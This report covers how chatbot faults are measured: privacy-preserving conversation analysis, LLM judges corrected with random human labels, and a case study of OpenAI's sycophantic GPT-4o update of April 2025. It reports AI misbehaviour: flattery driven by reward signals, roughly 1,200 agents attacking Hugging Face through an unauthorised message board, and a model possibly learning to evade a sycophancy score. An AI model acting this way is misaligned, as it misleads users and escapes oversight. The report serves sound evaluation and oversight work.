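1. A Claude model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions.
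3. A model gives each group a title and a short summary, again without private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify someone.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with children's medicines without seeing what any parent wrote. Analysts can study far more conversations this way than people could read, and can discover uses that nobody thought to look for. The company still has duties under privacy law because a model processes each conversation, but far fewer strangers see the text.

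An analyst who sees only a summary lacks the evidence to judge a reply. She might read that the chatbot gave advice about doses, when the fault is a misplaced decimal point in one of them. She also can't tell whether the model-written summary is inaccurate or leaves out the part that mattered. If the minimum group size were 500 users, a fault that affected 40 people would never appear as its own group, even if it were serious.

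Reviewers who cannot read the text also cannot write the free notes used in error analysis, because they see only the features the model recorded. A team can have the model look for a new fault once someone has described it, and can check the model's work on invented conversations or on those of people who agreed to human review. But this check is least reliable for the conversations users most wanted to keep private, because those may differ from both the invented and the volunteered ones.

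### Dividing the reading between people and models

Even with access to the full text, investigators may have too much to read. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the report's opening, three people worked on the investigation at OpenAI over a total of six days. At eight hours a day, they had 144 working hours between them. Reading the messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken 583 hours, not counting the agents' much longer transcripts.

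The investigators therefore had language models do most of the reading. Redwood Research, a non-profit that supplied one of the investigators, says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and allowed unusually heavy use of its models to analyse them. At public prices, that use would have cost about $400,000, enough to pay contractors for 8,000 hours at $50 an hour.

In a thread archived by The Code, the investigators said that a single model could process only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. The models' analyses often left out key details, and some were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators did their best to check the most important claims by hand.

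This was a sensible use of 144 hours, but a person who checks a model's claims against the transcript is much less likely to catch an omission than a false accusation, because nothing directs her to the passages the model missed. Reading some randomly chosen passages as well would give her a chance of finding an omission, though with this much text she could easily miss even a frequent one.

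## Can a model judge stretch a small number of human reviews?

Model judges can score thousands of replies cheaply, but some of their verdicts are wrong, and a team can't tell how many from the scores alone. A team that has both a judge and some human reviewers can divide the work in three ways:

- The judge replaces people. It scores every output and the team reports the result, usually after comparing a few of its scores with human labels.
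- The judge picks what people read. It flags outputs that look faulty, and people check only those.
- The judge scores everything, people label a random part, and the team uses the human labels to correct the judge's average.

Only a correction based on random human labels gives an estimate whose likely error the team can calculate without trusting the judge.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

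Teams that replace human reviewers with a model judge usually first check that its scores agree with human scores. In *HumanAgencyBench*, for example, people scored only a subset of the answers, to compare with the models' scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this practice uses human ratings to approve the judge and then discards them. Agreement can also vary widely within one project. Kim cites an empathy study by Kumar and colleagues, in which the weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the component of empathy.

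A judge with high agreement can still be biased if nearly all its errors are false alarms or nearly all are missed faults. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge which agrees with the correct labels on 95% of outputs can overestimate or underestimate a model's fault rate by up to five percentage points. With such a judge, a team could be sure which of two models is better only if they differed by more than ten points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them with the same certainty would require agreement above 99%.

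Grading models against another model's answers can badly distort their ranking. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Llama is 79% accurate. The resulting order was very different from the true one, because better models lost a point whenever they correctly answered a question that Llama got wrong.

Adjusting a judge's scores for known biases does not reliably make them more accurate. Many judges favour long answers, so a team might lower the scores of longer ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a collection of summaries in which people also tended to rate the longer ones higher. The judge's success rate at picking out the best summaries fell from 52% to 43%. Biases also differ between judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that length swayed o4-mini much more than Claude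 3.7 Sonnet.

If the judge picks what people read, reviewers can remove its false alarms. But as with any filter, they can't measure how common a problem is unless they also read a random sample of the outputs the judge didn't flag.

### Correcting the judge, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot fails to answer the user's question. It draws 10,000 replies at random from its traffic and can afford 500 human labels.

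1. The judge labels all 10,000 replies and flags 2,400 of them, or 24%.
2. The company draws 500 of the 10,000 at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. People flag 100 of the 500 (20%), and the judge had flagged 118 (23.6%). They agree on 80 of the flagged replies.
4. The average human label minus the average judge label is 20% − 23.6%, or −3.6 percentage points.
5. The company adds this difference to the judge's average for all 10,000 replies: 24% − 3.6% = 20.4%.

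The method works because the company chose the 500 replies at random. The average difference between the human and judge labels for those replies is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average difference across all 10,000, whatever mistakes the judge makes. If the judge had flagged every reply, its average would be 100% and the correction would be −80 points. The estimate would be 20%, the same as the estimate from the human labels alone.

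The idea comes from two-phase survey sampling, in which researchers take an easy measurement from a large sample and a more laborious one from part of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system, and to medians and regressions as well as averages. They acknowledge that survey statisticians already used their formula for an average, called the difference estimator. Egami (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies similar reasoning to documents labelled by language models. The analysis remains valid however biased those labels are, because the researcher controls each document's chance of getting a human label.

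This guarantee no longer holds if the team rewrites the judge's instructions until they fit the 500 human labels. The judge will then look more accurate on those replies than on the other 9,500, and the correction will be too small. Tuning on separate labels avoids this. Reviewers who can see the judge's verdicts may also copy some of its mistakes, which the correction would then miss.

### How much the judge adds

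In the example, the 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The correction reduces it to about 1.5. The company can do slightly better by giving the judge's verdicts less weight, since they predict the human labels only imperfectly. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average for all 10,000 replies and its average for the 500:

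20% + 0.63 × (24% − 23.6%) = 20.3%

The weight of 0.63 is the covariance between human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. With the best weight, the squared standard error is approximately

*s*² × [(1 − *R*²)/*n* + *R*²/*N*]

where *s*² is the variance of the human labels, *R*² is the share of that variance the judge predicts, *n* is the number of human labels and *N* is the number of outputs the judge scores. The first term is for the part of the human labels that the judge can't predict, so only more human labels can reduce it. The second is for the part it can predict, which the company measures on all 10,000 replies.

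Here *R*² is 0.44 and the standard error is 1.4 points. The company would need about 860 human labels to get the same standard error without the judge. The table shows what 500 labels are worth with judges of different quality.

| *R*² | Judge scores 10,000 outputs | Judge scores an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 550 | 556 |
| 0.3 | about 700 | 714 |
| 0.6 | about 1,160 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | about 2,080 | 2,500 |

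A poor judge adds little, however many outputs it scores. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most double the value of the human labels. On questions with two possible answers, for example, either the judge or the model is wrong whenever they disagree. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the judge is wrong in at least half of these cases. At least half of the answers it marks as wrong are therefore correct, which keeps *R*² at or below 0.5.

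In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, using a model judge rarely more than doubled the value of human labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for anyone evaluating a new model that may be better than every available judge. The limit should matter less when the judge has help that the model lacked, such as a reference answer, because the judge may then grade more accurately than the model answered.

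### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim rearranges the same variance formula to find how many human ratings a study needs. The estimator starts with a predicted human rating for every output, based on the judge's score. For each output that a person rated, it adds the human rating minus the prediction, divided by that output's chance of selection. It then divides the total by the number of outputs. Statisticians call this estimator "doubly robust" because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The team sets the selection chances itself, so it knows they are right.

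In one example, a team wants the precision of 200 human ratings. If *R*² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. Having the judge score more outputs helps less and less, and the team would always need at least 60 human ratings.

The team can also have people rate more of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 outputs, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. If people rate 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, these 94 ratings are as precise as 200 without a judge. A bad split can lose almost all of this reduction in ratings. With 150 outputs from the first group and 45 from the second, the same precision takes 195 ratings.

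Most of the saving in this example comes from having a judge at all. Rating the same share of both groups would take about 101 human ratings by Kim's formula, only seven more than the best split. Across the cases Kim examined, stratifying saved up to 12.9% when the judge was good in one group (0.8) and very poor in the other (0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%. A team that doesn't know where its judge is weak therefore loses little by rating the same share of both groups.

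Overestimating *R*² is a more serious mistake. Suppose a team estimates 0.7 from a small pilot, but the true value is 0.4. The 65 ratings will then be equivalent to about 106, not 200. The confidence interval will still be valid if the team calculates it from the final data, but it will be wider than planned. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking how the result changes across a plausible range.

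### Choosing outputs to test the judge

Pilots are often small because expert labels are expensive, so chance can make a judge look better or worse than it is. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, tried to reduce this error by choosing more carefully which outputs people label. Their method has three steps:

1. Several other models score the whole collection, and the team calculates how well the judge agrees with them.
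2. The team draws 20 random subsets of the size it can afford and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement across the whole collection.
3. People label that subset, and the team calculates the judge's agreement with them.

The method assumes that a subset with typical agreement between models will also have typical agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, with between 5 and 50 labels per trial. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 expert labels instead of 50, saving about $1,042 at $500 an hour.

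A team that runs one pilot can't count on that benefit. The method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was greatest with very few labels and had largely disappeared from single trials by 50 labels. The chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, so the team should draw new outputs for the human labels that correct the judge's average.

### Rare faults

Even an apparently accurate judge has a low *R*² for a rare fault. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of replies, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 10,000 replies, it flags about 109, of which 9 are faulty. For rare faults, *R*² is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flagged replies that are faulty, which here is about 0.07. With this judge, 500 random human labels give about as precise an estimate as 540 would without it.

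The simple correction would give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points compared with 0.14. The 500 replies contain around five false alarms, but the number varies by chance, and each one changes the estimate by 0.2 points. Giving the judge's verdicts a weight of about 0.08 avoids this loss of precision, but then they improve the estimate by almost nothing.

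The same judge is much more useful if the team also uses it to choose which replies people read. People could read all 109 flagged replies and a random 391 of the others, and the team would weight each reply by its chance of selection. The standard error then falls to about 0.06 points, as if people had labelled 2,900 random replies. But the estimate will jump if the 391 include the one faulty reply that the judge missed, as in the earlier example of a stratified sample with a filter.

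### Errors the judge shares with the model

A judge may miss a mistake for the same reason the model made it. If both learned from text that repeats a false claim about a drug, the judge will probably accept that claim in the model's answer. This is especially likely when they come from the same model family. Dorner and colleagues note that judges can also favour their own outputs.

A model can look better than another because it shares errors with the judge. Suppose two models each give faulty answers 10% of the time. The judge catches 80% of the faults in a rival company's model but only 50% of those in a model from its own family, and it wrongly flags 2% of the good answers from each. The measured fault rates will be 9.8% for the rival's model and 6.8% for the model from the judge's family.

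Human labels can correct this if the team calculates a separate correction for each model. Averaging the human-minus-judge differences across both models would raise both rates by the same amount and leave the false three-point gap. Using several judges helps only if they don't make the same mistakes, which is hard to check without human labels because judges that agree may all be wrong.

If the judge chooses which outputs people review, they won't see the errors it shares with the model. Having people label a random sample reveals some of these errors. But if the model makes a false claim about a drug, the judge accepts it, and the reviewers believe it too, their labels will match the judge's, and using those labels to correct the judge's scores won't account for the error.

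### Judges that change

A correction applies only to one version of the judge with one set of instructions. Suppose the company in the earlier example gets an updated judge that flags 27% of the same 10,000 replies instead of 24%. If the company reuses the old correction of −3.6 points, its estimate rises from 20.4% to 23.4% even though no reply has changed.

Rescoring the 500 human-labelled replies with the new judge would solve this for the old traffic. But next month's replies need new human labels, because changes in the chatbot or its users can also change how often the judge is wrong. A company that uses a judge through another firm's service needs to know when that firm updates the model.

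Verdicts can also change without an update. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when run again at a setting that allows random variation. A team should save the judge's original verdicts and use them throughout the calculation.

### When the human labels are wrong

The corrected estimate shows what the human reviewers would probably have reported if they had labelled all 10,000 replies. If they would have missed a third of the faults, the estimate leaves them out too. Kim's method likewise treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't account for unreliable raters.

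The correction may even count a judge's correct flags as mistakes. In the worked example, the judge flagged 38 replies that people passed, and the correction treated all 38 as the judge's mistakes. If a specialist found that 25 of those replies were faulty, people should have flagged 125 of the 500 replies, or 25%, not 20%. Having a specialist reread the disagreements would fix some of these errors, but wouldn't find faults that people and the judge both missed.

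Inconsistent human labels also limit how much a judge can help. In the kidney disease study, a single clinician's empathy rating had a reliability of about 0.55. Even a judge that perfectly predicted the clinicians' shared view would have an *R*² of only about 0.55 against one clinician's ratings, because the rest of the variation comes from individual clinicians.

Some disagreements have no clear right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study using the same written rules. In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among people and between 0.29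 and 0.44 for the same models.

Models also tended to disagree with people on the texts that people disagreed about among themselves. In the studies with better agreement, models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but 66% when they didn't. Rewriting the rules for one study raised alpha among people from about 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the newer models too. A team whose judge disagrees with its reviewers should therefore check the rubric before concluding that either is wrong.

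Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people read the texts on which several models disagree, because these are likely to expose unclear rules. They would start with a small random sample, though, which is sensible because models that all misread a text in the same way won't disagree about it.

They also propose reporting a range when the rules permit either label. Suppose 30 of the 500 human labels could reasonably go either way, and reviewers flagged 12 of those 30 as faulty. Counting all 30 as sound gives a fault rate of 17.6%, and counting them all as faulty gives 23.6%, before allowing for sampling error. The range is wide, but collecting more labels under the same rubric would not settle how to count the ambiguous outputs.

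These results are weaker evidence that models are right, because people and models can agree by sharing a misunderstanding. The three researchers had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have agreed with each other more often and set a higher standard for the models. The tasks were also yes-or-no questions about political texts, which are easier to answer from the text alone than whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe.

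### Should judges replace crowd workers?

The case for replacing crowd workers with models is strongest for simple labels. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers much less than recent models did, even though the study disabled copying and pasting to discourage chatbot use. Where workers can paste the task into a chatbot, a team may be paying human rates for labels that a model produced.

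Model judges are also far cheaper than human reviewers. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. Both marked errors in computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Labelling 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with the model o3-mini. The researchers checked samples of the marks and judged 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the workers' to be correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the models' sample also included marks from a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles.

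By those figures, about half of the marks from either source were not fully correct. The two sources also often found different errors. The models' correct marks overlapped with the workers' by only 24% when the type of error also had to match, and by 51% when it didn't. A team that replaced the workers with models would save money but miss errors that only the workers had found. On the propaganda task, where experts supplied the human labels, the best model's agreement with the experts was about half as high as the experts' agreement with each other.

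Crowd workers' mistakes are also less likely to repeat across a whole collection, whereas a single model judge will apply the same misunderstanding to all 10,000 outputs. According to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025), most of the evidence in favour of models comes from labelling tasks, not from writing or complex judgement. If the question is whether people find a reply rude, crowd workers are members of the public, so their reactions are evidence, while a model judge can only predict those reactions.

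For questions with a definite answer, a team can test whether the judge or a crowd better predicts specialists' labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any cheap substitute for expert labels, including crowd workers. The team can have specialists label a random part of the outputs, then calculate *R*² for the judge and for the crowd. If the two are about equal, the judge is the obvious choice at these prices. The money saved on 1,000 crowd labels would pay for about ten more specialist labels at the earlier rate of $50 each.

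## What would each method report about the same fault?

In April 2025 OpenAI checked an update to GPT-4o with automatic tests, feedback from users and spot checks by its own experts. The results conflicted, but the company released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. On 2 May it published a detailed account of how it had made the decision to release the update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

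GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

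*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred replies from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

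The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also gave HH a "vibe check". A member of that team told the journalists that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had to weigh some of its experts' bad feeling about the update against good test scores and satisfied users, and it decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

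The two accounts differ on how clearly the experts had identified the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if staff talked about the problem without recording it as a test result.

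### Why the signals conflicted

The automatic tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, so a model could flatter people and still score well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also included questions about suicide and health, but someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is neither malicious nor in obvious danger.

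The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and how much people used each version. In experiments, people have rated sycophantic replies more highly, so sycophancy could have improved the model's results on these measures. The test was also a poor check on the training, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn the same kind of approval.

The experts judged the model's behavior over a conversation against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which already discouraged sycophancy. But their impressions couldn't show whether the model flattered people in one conversation in five or one in fifty, so they were easy to outweigh with numbers from the A/B test.

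User feedback also conflicted. People in the A/B test liked the model, but many who wrote about it publicly after the launch hated it. An average can rise because many people are slightly more pleased, while public complaints come from the people who noticed the flattery. The user with the cereal cafe was doing their own spot check. Someone who deliberately asks about a bad idea can tell that praise for it is wrong, but someone who believes in the idea may give the same reply a thumbs-up.

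### Should OpenAI have listened to its testers?

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automatic tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements to consider, and says new models often seem slightly strange in ways that are hard to pin down. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He thinks OpenAI's training became more complex faster than its tests improved, and that the model's flattery was an error rather than a deliberate choice.

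Lambert also wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, users' average rating could have accurately summarized their experience and still been a bad basis for the decision, because the harm was concentrated in a few kinds of conversation.

Experts' impressions have weaknesses too. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University-hosted statistics blog, Jessica doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable or indicate much about its risks. She expects these judgements to change as people learn what models can do. But she thinks OpenAI was naive to treat personality as separate from safety when there was already evidence that models could persuade people of false things.

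The weight that the testers' warning deserved depends on how often they had objected to models that turned out fine. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious personality fault, and that testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update they object to then has a 12% chance of being bad. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a reliable warning or one that testers gave about most updates.

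Even a 12% chance would have justified a few days' delay to find out more. OpenAI described its choice as launching or withholding the update, but it could also have asked people to measure what was bothering the testers.

### What a planned sample could have added

The A/B test had already produced the conversations needed for this measurement. OpenAI could have drawn 1,000 replies at random from each version, mixed them, and had raters label them for sycophancy without knowing which version each came from.

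If 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of the new version's were sycophantic, the samples would differ by about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. That would leave little doubt that the new version was worse. If raters caught only 70% of the sycophantic replies from each version, the gap would shrink to 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.0, but the conclusion would be the same. At the contractor rate given earlier, the labels would cost $5,000.

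The raters should not be the people who wrote the prompts. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Outside raters have less reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's poem. They would still need a definition that separates sycophancy from ordinary encouragement, and they might apply it inconsistently, as raters often do with questions about tone.

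A labelled sample would also have measured the fault in both versions, whereas the A/B test could only show which one users preferred. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. If users had preferred GG to HH, OpenAI could have kept GG without learning that it had the same fault.

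None of this would have happened unless someone had put sycophancy on the list of things to label. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that work part of its release process. It also admits that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. The company had a rule against sycophancy, but no step before launch required anyone to count how often it occurred.

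### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural faults, including faults of personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its automatic and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and tell users about small updates and their known limitations.

The clearest evidence of change came three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model. On a fixed set of prompts testing for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI also took a random sample of replies from real use in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

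That is close to the planned sample that was missing in April. But OpenAI published only the relative change, and a 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. It didn't say how many replies it sampled or who labelled them. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same kind of score produced the published results, the model may have learned to avoid what the scoring detects, and both figures would leave out any flattery it doesn't detect.

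OpenAI then extended its tests to related faults. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI published forecasts of how often the model would break its rules. It expected about 47 in 100,000 replies to violate the harassment policy (99.9534% compliance). *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, though "partners" suggests organisations more than the volunteers OpenAI had promised to consult.

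Sycophancy results are harder to find in the 2026 reports on ChatGPT's default models. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers mental health and emotional reliance but not sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on an August update, has no section on it either. The 20 faults that Williams and colleagues tracked in their replay study don't include it. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results, but outsiders can no longer follow the trend.

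In the replay study, the closest match to this fault is encouraging harmful emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues found it in 12.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. They forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 32.1.

The August 2026 update also put OpenAI in a position similar to the one it faced in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. But an online experiment with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI launched the update and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

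This time the online experiment checked for the fault itself as well as users' approval, which is an improvement. But harmful replies about self-harm are rare. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and at that rate an experiment with 100,000 replies would contain about four. If the rate doubled, there would be about seven, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment, so it's hard to judge how reassuring the result was. In 2025 it had promised to block launches over behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", but it hadn't said how bad the other evidence would have to be.

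### A constructed comparison

The GPT-4o case can't show what each method would have reported under equal conditions, because nobody knows how common the fault was. An invented example can. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a month, and three faults never occur in the same conversation:

- In 5% of conversations, it flatters the user, who likes it.
- In 1%, it answers in the wrong language, which annoys the user.
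- In 0.05%, it gives a wrong drug dose, which the user can't recognise.

Suppose also that users rate 1% of their conversations and give a thumbs-down to 20% of those they rate. When the model flatters them, only 10% of their ratings are thumbs-down. When it replies in the wrong language, they rate 5% of the conversations, and 95% of those ratings are thumbs-down. A wrong dose doesn't change how often they rate or what rating they give. The table compares the results. Its last row assumes that readers miss 30% of the faults in the conversations they read.

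| | Flattery | Wrong language | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the fault | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share of all conversations | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of thumbs-down conversations | 2.1% | 19.8% | 0.04% |
| Chance that 50 random conversations include it | 92% | 39% | 2.5% |
| Expected cases in a random 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected cases found by readers who catch 70% | 35 | 7 | 0.35 |

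**User feedback.** The company receives 10,400 ratings, of which 2,405 are negative. Replies in the wrong language account for 475 of these, so a team that reads complaints will find this fault almost at once and may think it is 20 times as common as it is. Flattery accounts for only 50 negative ratings. If the chatbot began to flatter twice as many people, its overall approval would rise from 76.9% to 77.4%, and the team might conclude that the chatbot had improved.

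Users' written reactions would probably give a similar picture. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's guidelines. A search for worsening moods would find replies in the wrong language but miss most of the flattery, because flattered users are enjoying themselves.

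Only one of the negative ratings comes from a conversation with a wrong dose, and that user was unhappy about something else. People sometimes discover a fault later, like the user Sheahan describes who complained after running a spreadsheet macro that deleted all their data. But someone who feels ill after taking the wrong dose may blame the illness they were treating, or may never return to the conversation to rate it.

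Spot checkers usually choose which conversations to open, but suppose one takes 50 at random. She will probably see flattery two or three times, but she may not record it, because a single warm reply is easy to excuse. She has a 39% chance of seeing the wrong language and will almost certainly recognise it if she does. Her chance of seeing a wrong dose is 2.5%. If she catches only 70% of the faults she sees, her chances of finding each at least once fall to 83% for flattery, 30% for the wrong language and 1.7% for a wrong dose.

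As in the earlier example, a pharmacist who already suspected wrong doses could do far better by reading only conversations about medicines.

In a **random sample of 1,000** outputs, perfect readers would typically find 50 cases of flattery (5%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 6.5%) and ten of the wrong language (1%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%). Of the three methods, only random sampling would show that flattery is five times as common as the wrong language.

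The sample of 1,000 conversations measures the wrong-dose fault poorly, and no result from it would match the true rate of 0.05%. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no wrong doses, in which case the team can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, six times the true figure. If it contains one, the estimate is 0.1%, twice the true figure.

Readers who miss 30% of the faults and raise no false alarms would typically find 35 cases of flattery and report a rate of 3.5%. The 95% interval would run from 2.5% to 4.8%, which excludes the true rate of 5%, because the interval accounts for sampling error but not for faults that readers miss. These readers would report a rate of about 0.7% for outputs in the wrong language, and their chance of finding at least one wrong dose would fall from 39% to 30%.

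The assumed 70% catch rate is also probably too high for some faults. Anyone can see that a reply is in the wrong language, but a reader without medical training might notice only one wrong dose in ten. Her chance of finding any wrong doses in the sample would then be about 5%.

Measuring the rate of wrong doses with the standard error used earlier, a quarter of the prevalence, would take about 32,000 readings. At $50 each for a specialist, that comes to $1.6 million. If all 500 wrong doses were among 20,000 conversations about medicines, sampling only from those would take about 620 readings and cost $31,000. But the team would first have to suspect that doses were a problem, and they would probably have found no reason to in a random sample of 1,000 conversations.

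### The three methods side by side

The costs in this table assume three minutes per conversation at $50 an hour, with one reader for each.

| | User feedback | Spot check | Systematic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Faults that users notice and dislike | Faults nobody has named, and rare ones if the checker knows where to look | Faults that raters can recognise, if they are common enough to appear in the sample |
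| Does it yield a prevalence? | No, only a rate among people who respond | No | Yes, with a margin of error, for the conversations on the list |
| Main bias | Users choose whether to respond, and may like the fault | The checker chooses what to read and what counts as a fault | Some conversations are missing from the list, and raters overlook some faults |
| Repeatability | Averages are steady with many ratings, but shift when different users respond | Poor, though others can confirm a particular finding | Good, if the sampling rule, rubric and quality of raters stay the same |
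| Cost | Almost nothing to collect | About $125 for 50 conversations | About $2,500 for 1,000 conversations, or $50,000 with specialists at the earlier rate |
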